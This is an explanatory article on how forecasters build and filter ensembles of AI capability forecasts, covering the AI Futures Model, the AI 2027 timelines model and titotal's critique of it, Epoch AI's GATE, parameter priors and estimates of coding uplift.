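# Building and filtering ensembles of AI capability forecasts

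## What an ensemble of AI forecasts is

An ensemble of AI forecasts is a set of model runs or written scenarios that forecasters consider together, each describing one way AI could develop. The members differ in their assumptions about things nobody has measured well, such as how fast AI is improving now or how much it already speeds up the people who build it. With ten thousand runs, a forecaster can calculate what share reach a milestone by 2028, instead of giving the single date that one run produces, and can discard the runs that new evidence contradicts. Weather and climate forecasters have long used ensembles, but AI forecasters have less data and many of their inputs are guesses.

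One group that does this publicly is the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Its AI Futures Model simulates how AI systems might take over the work of building better AI.

### What the forecasts measure

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. Most forecasters use the software-task measurements published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

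Effective compute is training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system) multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calls an algorithmic multiplier. If a developer doubles its training compute and also finds a method that needs only a third of the compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. The idea is imprecise because judging whether two results are the same requires some measure of capability. The AI Futures Project concedes that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

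Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, and 2x means engineers finish two weeks of work in one week.

Two milestones recur, the Automated Coder (AC) and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines an AC as an AI so good at software that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An SAR can do all of AI research and development, including deciding which experiments are worth running, and so makes human researchers obsolete. A company with an AC could still need people to choose its research directions.

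### Models, members and filters

A model here is a set of equations that turns assumptions into a path over time, not an AI system such as GPT-6. A parameter is a number in those equations that the forecaster has to supply. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a METR research note by Thomas Kwa, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and offers an alternative with 8. Running a model with one complete set of parameter values produces one trajectory, such as the path of coding uplift from 2026 to 2035, and that run is one member of the ensemble.

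The prior distribution is the spread of values that the forecaster thinks plausible for a parameter before checking any run against data. Some priors are based on measurements and others on very little evidence. *Direct approach interactive model*, an older model from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, has a parameter for how quickly trained human judges can tell machine-written text from real text. Epoch AI polled its own staff and settled on a distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. It called this perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model. The 85th percentile is about 30 times the 15th, which shows how wide some priors are.

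A hindcast is a model's output for a past period, which the forecaster compares with what happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to past capability data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Hindcasting works for a trend with years of history, but it works badly for the effect that matters most in models of automated research. METR considers a hindcast of its eight-parameter model likely infeasible because AI automated hardly any AI research before 2025.

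Filtering means keeping, discarding or reweighting members according to how well they match observations. The tolerance is how far a member may differ from an observation and still be kept. Epoch AI did a simple version when it adjusted its Direct approach distribution to reflect the absence of transformative AI at about 10^25 operations, the scale of the largest training run up to then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues kept the AI Futures Model's parameter distributions unchanged and selected the trajectories in which AI assistance had already raised the overall pace of AI progress by about 1.7x. They derived that figure from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The figure is itself an estimate, and outsiders can examine only part of its basis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence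 that METR found most informative.

The spread is the width of the ensemble's results, which forecasters usually give as the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If 10% of the runs reach AC by January 2027 and 90% reach it by April 2030, the spread is a little over three years.

### Three kinds of ensemble

The AI Futures Model produces the most familiar kind of ensemble by running one set of equations many times with different parameter values. A computer draws the values at random from the prior distributions, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* used this procedure with log-uniform distributions, which make each doubling within a parameter's range equally likely. METR used triangular distributions, which peak at a favoured value and fall in a straight line on either side. It plotted 40 sampled trajectories,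 most of which reach 99% automation of AI research by the early to mid 2030s.

Each member of such an ensemble is a random draw and counts equally, so if 300 runs in 1,000 reach AC before 2028, the ensemble gives that outcome a 30% probability. That figure is conditional on the equations and the priors, and more runs make it more precise without making it more likely to be right. The spread of the runs doesn't reflect doubt about the equations themselves, which forecasters call structural uncertainty. For example, the automated share of AI research in METR's model approaches 100% but by assumption never reaches it, so no choice of parameter values will produce a run with full automation. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off above 100%, at 105% by default, so some level of capability is always enough to automate all coding.

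An ensemble of several models with different structures can express that kind of doubt. The choice of model can change a forecast by years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a model that ties growth in time horizon to growth in compute predicts one-month horizons at 80% reliability 7 years later than simply extrapolating the trend does. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared their filtered model with five simple methods. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste (skill in choosing and interpreting experiments) put SAR in the second half of 2027, while an exponential extrapolation of how much AI company staff say AI speeds them up put it in mid-2028.

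The mathematics doesn't determine how probable each of these models is, so a forecaster has to assign weights or show the results side by side and leave the reader to judge. The AI Futures Project assigned weights in August 2026, when it estimated the effective compute needed for AC in three ways (from time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue) and combined the results as a weighted mixture, with most weight on uplift. The three methods shared the rest of the model, so they were only partly separate models. All three gave similar AC dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging, though agreement among three unrelated models would be stronger evidence. Any ensemble includes only the models that somebody thought to build, so there is no basis for treating the range of their results as a 10th-to-90th percentile interval.

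The remaining kind is the written scenario. The best-known example in AI is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the co-authors, describes a story in which coding agents speed up AI research in 2027. In the story, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Meanwhile, the US government brings AI companies under its influence, and China steals the weights (the trained parameters) of the leading American system. The story splits into two branches near the end. A scenario can include things nobody has an equation for, such as how governments react and in what order events trigger one another.

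The scenarios in such an ensemble, however, carry no usable probabilities. Each added detail makes a story less likely to happen, even though it makes the story easier to picture. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that he and his coauthors gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs adopt in the story, and added that "anything you say individually will be unlikely". It is therefore a mistake to count scenarios as if they were random draws. For example, two published branches do not have a 50% chance each. *AI 2027* gives its probabilities in numerical forecasts published alongside the story.

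### One run by hand

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a model small enough to work on paper. Its one structural assumption is that coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The subtraction is there because an uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the part above 1 is what AI contributes, and that part is what doubles. The model has three parameters:

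- u, the present coding uplift
- D, the present doubling time of (uplift − 1), in months
- U, the uplift that corresponds to AC

After t months, uplift − 1 equals (u − 1) × 2^(t/D). AC arrives when this reaches U − 1. Solving for t gives

months to AC = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, D = 5 and U = 20, based on an uplift study, staff surveys at Anthropic and the judgement of colleagues. The fraction is then 19/1, its base-2 logarithm is about 4.25, and 4.25 doublings of 5 months take about 21 months. Counted from mid-August 2026, that puts the arrival of AC in May 2028, the date the authors' web app shows for these inputs.

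Uplift is 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November, 17x in April 2028 and 20x a month later, so more than half of the total rise falls in the last six months. If the doubling time is changed to 7 months and everything else stays the same, uplift in January 2027 is 2.6x instead of 3x, a gap that a survey of engineers could easily miss. Yet AC slips by more than eight months, to early February 2029. Members that look nearly the same when the forecaster checks them can predict very different AC dates, which limits what any filter on early data can do.

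### Why one run is not a forecast

The formula turns three guesses into a date without a probability, but it does show which guesses matter most. The waiting time is proportional to D, so a 40% error in the doubling time produces a 40% error in the wait. The two uplift values are inside a logarithm, so errors in them change the date less. If present uplift is 1.5x instead of 2x, AC comes one doubling later, in October 2028. Raising U from 20 to 32, the median in the full AI Futures Model, delays AC by about three and a half months. Larger models can be much more sensitive to their inputs. According to METR, changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Model, which governs whether successive doublings of time horizon get easier, could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

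A single run with every parameter set to its median may not give the median result of the ensemble. When Lifland and colleagues extrapolated research taste in November, the SAR date was July or September 2027 depending on whether they took parameter uncertainty into account. This two-month gap is small, but the gap can be larger with lopsided priors and more parameters.

The full model also differs from the hand calculation in structure. The hand calculation holds the doubling time constant. In the full model, as the AI Futures Project explains, the doubling time of (uplift − 1) shrinks as AC approaches, and the growth of effective compute depends on trends in hardware and staff and on the automation of research. The full model also calculates U rather than taking it as a parameter. The two describe AI progress differently, and no value of D makes the simple formula match the full model.

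What the three authors published as their forecasts in August 2026 were distributions, which started from the full model and included each author's own adjustments for whatever it leaves out:

| Author | 10th percentile for AC | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

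Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the run by hand. He took the full model's output with his own parameters, moved it one month earlier and narrowed it slightly. Lifland used the same equations and ended with a spread of more than forty years. All three distributions assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown would not prove them wrong. The medians also change over time. Kokotajlo's had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of the year, according to the AI Futures Project.

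### The order of the work

To turn the hand calculation into an ensemble, a forecaster first settles the structure by deciding whether (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate and whether to run a rival model beside it. The forecaster then replaces the single values of u, D and U with ranges and decides which of them tend to be high or low together. A computer draws a few thousand sets of values and works the formula for each. (Scenario writers choose their members by hand instead, which is harder to do without bias.) Next, the forecaster checks the members against data and drops or down-weights those that miss by more than the tolerance. The spread of what remains is the forecast. Finally, the forecaster tests it by checking whether ensembles built this way have put sensible probabilities on things that later happened.

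The order matters most when it comes to setting the ranges before seeing the dates, because a forecaster who already knows which inputs give which year can drift towards a preferred answer without meaning to. The AI Futures Project authors wrote that they tried not to look at results while choosing their parameters in August 2026. The one exception they disclosed was that Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift values.

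## Choosing the structure of the model

Forecasters choose the equations before the parameters because the equations limit what any draw of parameters can produce. In the three-parameter uplift model, (uplift − 1) keeps doubling at a constant rate, so no doubling time can produce a run in which progress rises quickly to 10x and then stalls. A very long doubling time would instead make progress slow from the start. A forecaster who gives a stall at 10x a 15% chance therefore needs a different equation to represent it.

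Most of the structures in use today are based on a 2020 report. Forecasters changed them when they found something important that the old equations couldn't represent.

### A threshold of compute

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) models the arrival of transformative AI (AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution) as the crossing of a threshold. One side of the calculation is the compute needed to train such a system. Nobody could measure that in 2020, so Cotra estimated it from anchors, which are biological quantities that might resemble the training requirement. Examples are the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up and, at the high end, the computation that nervous systems performed over the whole of evolution.

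The anchors differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and Cotra combined them as a weighted mixture. Each draw first picks an anchor, with a probability equal to its weight, and then picks a compute requirement from that anchor's distribution. To use invented numbers, if one anchor centres on 10^28 operations with 40% of the weight and another centres on 10^36 with 60%, averaging their exponents gives about 10^33, which is unlikely under either anchor. The mixture keeps the two peaks separate, so 40% of the runs draw from the lower anchor and 60% from the higher one.

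The model also estimates the effective compute that a developer can afford, which rises as budgets grow, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. In each run, transformative AI arrives when affordable effective compute passes the requirement. This three-factor core, as *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes it, was the starting point for the models that followed. Its main gap is that AI has no effect until it crosses the threshold. The forecaster supplies the path of algorithmic progress, so no set of parameters produces a run in which partly capable AI helps researchers build the next system sooner.

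### Research that feeds on its own results

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) closed that gap by replacing the single threshold with a range. In his report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, he combined Cotra's framework with economists' models of automation, such as one by Aghion, Jones and Jones. The result is a loop:

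1. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do.
3. That share, together with the compute available for running AI systems and for experiments, determines how much research gets done.
4. Research raises software efficiency, which goes back into step 1.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that links AI development to the whole economy, contains a compact equation for step 4. For software it is

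growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where

- S is software efficiency, the number of effective operations that one actual operation is worth
- I is spending on software research
- θ sets how productive research is overall
- λ sets how strongly extra spending speeds up research (below 1, doubling the spending less than doubles the growth rate)
- φ sets how past progress affects further progress (if it is positive, ideas get harder to find, and if it is negative, they get easier)

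Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Growth comes from research inside the model, but when φ is positive, a fixed research budget produces less and less growth. For S to grow at a steady rate, spending has to keep growing, and the growth rate of S is then λ/φ times that of spending. With λ at 0.5 and φ at 1, spending that rises 40% a year supports software growth of about 18% a year.

Epoch AI also gave step 2 an exact form. Below a starting level of effective compute, AI does only the tasks it already does. Between that level and the level for full automation, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. If that range covers four orders of magnitude and AI starts with 10% of tasks, each tenfold increase adds 22.5 percentage points, so AI does 55% of tasks after two increases. The model has no tasks that more compute can't automate, so every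 run that accumulates enough compute ends in full automation. In METR's eight-parameter model, by contrast, every run falls short of 100%.

The two models represent the feedback loop differently. In Davidson's model, AI adds to research directly by taking over research tasks. In *GATE*, the research input is total R&D spending, so Epoch AI does not have to track human and AI researchers separately. Automation raises economic output, which pays for more research. An imaginary planner chooses the spending to maximise the value of consumption over time, and in the baseline version the planner has perfect foresight. Baseline runs therefore cannot contain an investment bubble in which companies overspend on AI and then cut back, whatever parameters the user sets.

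The growth equation also gives a condition for runaway progress. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of research grows in proportion to S because more efficient software lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − φ). If λ is larger than φ, each doubling of S takes less time than the last, about 13% less when λ − φ is 0.2. When λ − φ is −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% more time.

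If each interval is shorter than the last by a fixed fraction, the intervals add up to a finite total, so without a ceiling S would become infinite on a particular date. *GATE* prevents this with ceilings. Growth in hardware and software efficiency slows as each approaches a maximum that the user sets, and waste heat limits how much compute anyone can use. Epoch AI added the ceilings because hardware faces known physical limits and some algorithms have already reached the best running time that theory allows.

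### A critique of the AI 2027 timelines model

The AI 2027 team built its timelines model around METR's time horizons instead of a compute requirement based on the brain. The model forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extended the time horizon trend until it reached a length that the forecasters thought was sufficient for an SC. They gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve, which grows faster than an exponential, and most of the rest to an exponential.

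In June 2025 that curve drew a long attack from a pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The AI 2027 team had described the curve in words, as one where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Written as an equation, it is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(log 2 / log(1 − α))

where H₀ is the starting time horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. The team's central values were 15 minutes, 4.5 months and 10%. Before any allowance for AI speeding up research, the curve compares with a plain exponential like this:

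| Months from start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

All the doublings together take T₀/α, or 45 months, whatever the value of H₀. As titotal pointed out, a forecaster could start with a time horizon of a nanosecond, require a horizon of a trillion years for an SC, and still get an SC before the end of 2029. The fraction α strongly affects the date, yet the original model fixed it at 10% in every superexponential run.

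Past data could not justify the choice of curve either. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, one of the AI 2027 type and the other a gentler superexponential. Both matched the past closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. A further exercise used six curves, each with a plausible reason for trusting particular data points, and produced dates for superhuman coding from mid-2026 to never.

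The model also did badly when titotal ran it backwards. The AI 2027 team had also added a speed-up to every curve, including the one it called exponential, to account for AI accelerating AI research. When the model was run back to 2022, the research multiplier fell to about 0.6, although a multiplier of 1 was supposed to mean no help from AI. This implied that research had sped up by about 66% since 2022, whereas one of the model's own forecasters had estimated 3% to 30%. With the speed-up included, the central superexponential curve did not match METR's historical time horizons at all, and the exponential one matched them loosely.

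The text also differed from the code. The team's preferred method began with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning engineering. The write-up showed a logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted to past scores, but the code used dates entered by each forecaster instead of a fit. A widely shared graph of the time horizon forecast did not come from the model either, so comparing new AI systems with it did not test the model. The graph's caption also gave a 15% reduction in doubling time per doubling, while the model used 10%.

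### What the authors conceded and what they defended

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, traced the multiplier of 0.6 to a bug. The code raised the research multiplier from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at SC in equal proportional steps, so its halfway value was the geometric mean of the two, 3.06. The team had meant to subtract 1 first, as in the uplift model, and raise the result from 0.1 to 7.5 in the same way, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. Leaving out the subtraction made AI look much more useful in the middle of the run than the forecasters believed.

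Fixing the bug made the median SC date nine months later. That fix, corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own moved the median under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Such revisions may be normal in a young field, as the team said, but this shift of more than two years came from repairs to the model, not from anything AI systems had done. After the bug fix, the superexponential curve fitted past time horizons much better, while the exponential fitted the earliest points worse. The team attributed the good fit partly to luck, because they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing.

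They still defended the superexponential curve, and wrote that it should have had more than 45% of the weight. Their main argument was that time horizon measures a task by how long people need for it, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite level of capability has to bend upwards. titotal had found the idea of an infinite time horizon unreasonable, taking it to mean a task that a person would need infinite time to finish. Much of the dispute disappears once both sides say whether they are measuring tasks against people or by some intrinsic difficulty such as the number of steps. The curve's defenders also argued that very long tasks all draw on the same skills of planning and correcting mistakes, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than going from one minute to two.

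These arguments make some superexponential curve plausible at long horizons. They don't establish that the reduction is a constant 10%, or that growth is already superexponential at horizons of minutes. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He judged the team's formula too aggressive at short horizons, but kept it because he found nothing better that was equally simple.

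The authors replied to the nanosecond example that anyone who lowers the starting horizon (H₀) should also lengthen the first doubling time (T₀), because how easy a doubling is depends on the AI's capability, not the date. That is a fair answer, but it means a forecaster can't change the two independently.

The authors rejected the charge that the text misrepresented the code, but they clarified the write-up and agreed that they should have used a real model run for the graph or labelled it more clearly. They also found another bug in the graph, which made each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon 15% easier, rather than each doubling of the time horizon itself, as they had intended. The critic titotal had already withdrawn one accusation, that the write-up left out the RE-Bench dates.

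### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released its new model, without the RE-Bench step. With median parameters, the new model predicted SC about five years later than the superexponential version of the old one. The group attributed roughly two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on research before SC, and another to treating compute for experiments as an input to research. The rest came from slower growth in compute and staff and from revised parameter values.

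Part of the change corrected a mistake that is easy to see in the growth equation. The old model in effect set φ to zero, so permanently doubling research speed permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. With a positive φ, the boost to growth fades as ideas get harder to find. The authors hadn't realised they were making this assumption, and they could not have discovered it by sampling from their priors.

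The new model runs on one set of equations throughout, and its three stages mark where different parts of the loop matter most.

Stage 1 lasts until AC. The December version based this stage mainly on METR's time horizon trend. It expressed the trend as a function of effective compute so that slower growth in chips or staff would slow the trend and automated research would speed it up.

In Stage 2, which lasts from AC to SAR, research taste becomes the most important factor. Automated coders let a company carry out experiments faster, but experiments use compute, and even a company with unlimited coders has a limited number of chips. Better taste makes each experiment more useful. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste already is when AC arrives, how fast it improves, and how much the faster coding helps when compute is scarce.

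Stage 3 begins once AI does all the research and ends as capability levels off near a limit. Here the authors look for a condition they call a taste-only singularity. They hold coding ability and compute fixed, let only research taste improve, and ask whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. The answer depends on

- how much more the best human researchers get from an experiment than the median researcher does
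- how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly new ideas get harder to find

The comparison resembles the one between λ and φ, with the extra research coming from improving taste. If taste improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, doublings speed up. With the median parameters of December 2025, each doubling took about 20% longer than the one before. Runs without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence because compute keeps growing, but they generally take longer.

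Until August 2026, the model's simulations could apply better algorithms before anyone had trained a new AI system with them. An update that month added the training runs, which made very fast takeoffs less common. Changing a prior could not have represented this delay, because the equations didn't include it.

### Three ways to set the compute needed for AC

In every version of the AI Futures Model, AC arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. The model resembles Cotra's in this respect, but it estimates the level using evidence from AI systems instead of biology. The December version used only time horizon to set the level, and the August 2026 update added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives.

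To use time horizon, a forecaster chooses the horizon that an AC would need and extends the relation between horizon and effective compute until it reaches that point. The method's great advantage is that it can use METR's measurements. But nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, and how much this matters depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the present horizon is 15 minutes, and compare a requirement of one working month (about 167 hours) with one of 100 working years. If every doubling needs the same number of orders of magnitude of effective compute, the longer requirement more than doubles the distance to AC. If each doubling needs 10% less than the one before, the longer requirement increases the distance by about 39%. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement can therefore predict dates for AC that are decades apart.

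Coding uplift enters through the part of the model that combines human and AI coding work. That part has three quantities to pin down:

- the present uplift
- how the difficulty of coding tasks varies, which determines whether automation comes gradually or nearly all at once
- the level of capability at which AI alone can do the full range of coding work

An estimate of today's uplift fixes one of these quantities. With the time horizon and revenue methods, the forecaster then gets the capability level for AC from the trend. With the uplift method, the forecaster instead enters the current doubling time of (uplift − 1), which constrains the remaining quantities, and reads the capability level for AC off the result. The authors prefer this method because the meaning of AC is much clearer in terms of uplift than time horizon, and because (uplift − 1) seems to grow more nearly exponentially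 as capability rises. The method's weakness is that estimates of present uplift rely heavily on surveys and judgement.

For revenue, the model uses a fitted exponential curve that relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster guesses the leading company's revenue when AC arrives, and the curve converts that into a capability level. Tying revenue to capability rather than to the calendar correctly lets a slowdown in data centre construction delay AC. However, revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers. The curve leaves out both, so its growth rate is set below the recent trend to allow for them.

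Each author runs the model with each method, then mixes the results using personal weights. An author who doubts that time horizon is very informative about AC can give that method a weight of 10% instead of inventing a compromise requirement. Cotra's mixture similarly let her keep conflicting anchors.

### One structure or several

There is a reasonable case for using a single small model. titotal objected that 11 data points can't support models with nine or more parameters, and that extra complexity makes it easier to build in the answer the forecaster wanted. The AI Futures Project replied that if a model leaves out an important effect, the forecaster has to adjust for it by intuition, which nobody can check. Both points hold for research automation, since the data can't determine how large its effect is, and leaving it out amounts to assuming the effect is zero. This is a good reason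 to run a small model and a large one side by side.

Adding structures to an ensemble is easy. For each member, the computer draws a structure according to the weights, then draws its parameters. The AI 2027 model already did this with exponential and superexponential curves. The weights can matter as much as anything else in the forecast. If one structure gives AC an 80% chance by 2028 and another gives it 20%, equal weights produce 50%, while a weight of one quarter on the faster structure produces 35%. If the forecaster publishes the result for each structure along with the mixture, readers can apply their own weights. Each member should also be labeled with its structure, because otherwise nobody will notice if a later filter removes nearly all the members with one structure.

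Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. In the table of time horizons above, the two curves are about 20% apart after a year, which is less than the uncertainty in most measurements, so a one-year forecast could use either. After three years they differ by a factor of about 150. A builder forecasting three years ahead without strong evidence for one curve should use both.

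## Setting parameter ranges and drawing the samples

Once a forecaster has chosen the equations, the rest of the build goes in this order:

1. List every parameter, with its unit and the date it refers to.
2. Mark each one as measured or judged.
3. Choose a distribution for each.
4. Decide which parameters tend to be high or low together, and set those correlations.
5. Draw a few thousand complete sets of values.
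6. Run the equations once for each set.
7. Sort the results and read off the percentiles.

A computer does the last three steps. The first four depend on the forecaster's judgement, so people who use identical equations can produce forecasts that differ by years.

### Measured and judged parameters

Few parameters are purely measured. Epoch AI's Direct approach model starts from a measured rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and multiplies it by a guess at how much faster or slower progress would be in potentially transformative AI. Epoch got this guess by polling its own staff. The guess has a median of about 0.66 in the published specification, which lowers the measured rate by about a third, so labelling the product "measured" would hide the effect of the poll.

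The same specification shows how a range can go out of date. Epoch AI's main text gives the measured rate an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775, but the appendix has a distribution with an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75, which matches an earlier staff poll that Epoch AI had said it no longer used. A builder can avoid this by keeping all the ranges in one file, with sources and dates, and generating both the model's inputs and the write-up's tables from that file.

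In April 2026, the AI Futures Project revised parameters of both kinds. Its earlier estimate of the present doubling time of METR's time horizon was 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut his median to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5 after METR published a new version of its measurements, along with results for newer AI systems. This parameter is mostly measured, but they still got different values from the same data. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon that an AC would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, a judgement he made because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate if every doubling takes equally long.

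These and some smaller changes brought Kokotajlo's median for AC forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast twice, as a data point in the trend and as a reason to lower the requirement. This can be legitimate, since the trend and the requirement are different inputs, but a forecaster should notice when one event moves several inputs in the same direction.

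### Why most ranges are lognormal

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that must be positive and that the forecaster knows only to within some factor, and compute requirements are the clearest example. If a forecaster's 10th percentile is 10^30 operations and the 90th is 10^42, an ordinary bell curve fitted to those percentiles gives a negative requirement in about one draw in ten, and a requirement between 10^30 and 10^39 in fewer than one in a thousand. With a lognormal fitted to the same percentiles, half the draws fall below 10^36 and half above.

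A compute requirement is also usually a product of several uncertain factors, such as the brain's computing speed, the length of a childhood and how inefficient AI training is compared with human learning. Its logarithm is then the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve.

Two percentiles are enough to define the distribution:

median = √(p10 × p90)

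σ = ln(p90 / p10) / 2.563

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, and 2.563 is the number of standard deviations between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve. For example, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens (word fragments) a judge would have to read to tell an AI's scientific writing from an expert's. Its 80% range was 2,000 to 222,000, which gives a median of about 21,000 and a σ of 1.84. The mean is about 114,000, more than five times the median, because a few very large draws pull it up, so forecasters usually report medians and percentiles.

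Forecasters usually use lognormal distributions for growth rates too, but they have to specify which quantity is lognormal. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that algorithms improve by between 2x and 12x a year. If the yearly factor is lognormal, the median is 4.9x and the 99th percentile is about 25x. If the doubling time is lognormal, the same 80% range gives a median of 3.7x and a 99th percentile of about 65x. Using a lognormal yearly factor also means that algorithms get worse in about 1% of draws, which can't happen with a lognormal doubling time.

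The ends of the range matter more with the log-uniform and triangular distributions that some forecasters use. Forethought needed a range for r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Forethought started with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, adjusted it to 1.2, then divided and multiplied that by three to get bounds of 0.4 and 3.6. A log-uniform distribution between those bounds has 58% of its probability above 1. Forethought's forecast that software progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate once AI has taken over AI research therefore follows from the bounds alone, before any simulation is run.

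A range with hard ends also rules out every value outside it. None of Forethought's runs can have an initial speed-up above 32x. Forethought collected one estimate of 417x, although that was for a more capable AI than the one it modelled.

### Algorithmic progress as an input

Published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models include about 3x a year, about 6x a year (with a range of 1x to 50x), and 16x to 60x a year for "catch-up progress". Much of the disagreement is about definitions.

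The figure of 3x describes training efficiency, meaning how much less compute developers need each year to train a system to a given performance. Forethought cites a similar estimate from Epoch AI, a doubling every eight or nine months, which is 2.5x to 2.8x a year. It then made two adjustments:

- Epoch AI's estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. Forethought shortened the doubling time to six months to include them, which is 4x a year.
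- Forethought then changed the unit, counting software as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Better training methods also produce more capable systems, which are worth more than extra copies, so it shortened the doubling time again to three months, or 16x a year.

The rate rose about sixfold without any new measurement. Estimates also get higher and less certain when researchers credit algorithms with every gain that extra compute doesn't explain, including gains from better data. The range around the 6x figure is too wide to settle the matter, since it starts at no progress and covers most of the catch-up range.

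Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a level that a leading system has already reached. Followers know that the level is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs, but neither advantage helps the leader go further. A rate of 16x to 60x therefore suits a model of how soon competitors catch up. The efficiency figure is closer to the right rate for a model of the leading developer, with some allowance for gains after the main training run. METR used 5x a year in its eight-parameter model and called its parameter values basically educated guesses.

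A measured rate of progress also includes the help researchers already get from AI. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project treated the present rate as what people would have achieved without AI. It therefore underestimated how fast effective compute was growing, so each doubling of time horizon seemed to need less effective compute than it did. The error would have made the forecast date for AC too early.

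### Coding uplift as an input

Estimates of present coding uplift differ even more. METR's study found 1.04x to 1.2x, while Anthropic's internal survey of April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4x. In the three-parameter model, the quantity that grows is (uplift − 1), which is 0.04 to 0.2 using METR's figures and 3 using Anthropic's, a difference of at least fifteenfold.

METR thinks its own result is too low because, as Lifland and colleagues report, people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's figure is probably too high because its staff estimated their own speed-up, and earlier METR research found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But some of the gap between the two figures may be real, because Anthropic's engineers had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest AI system.

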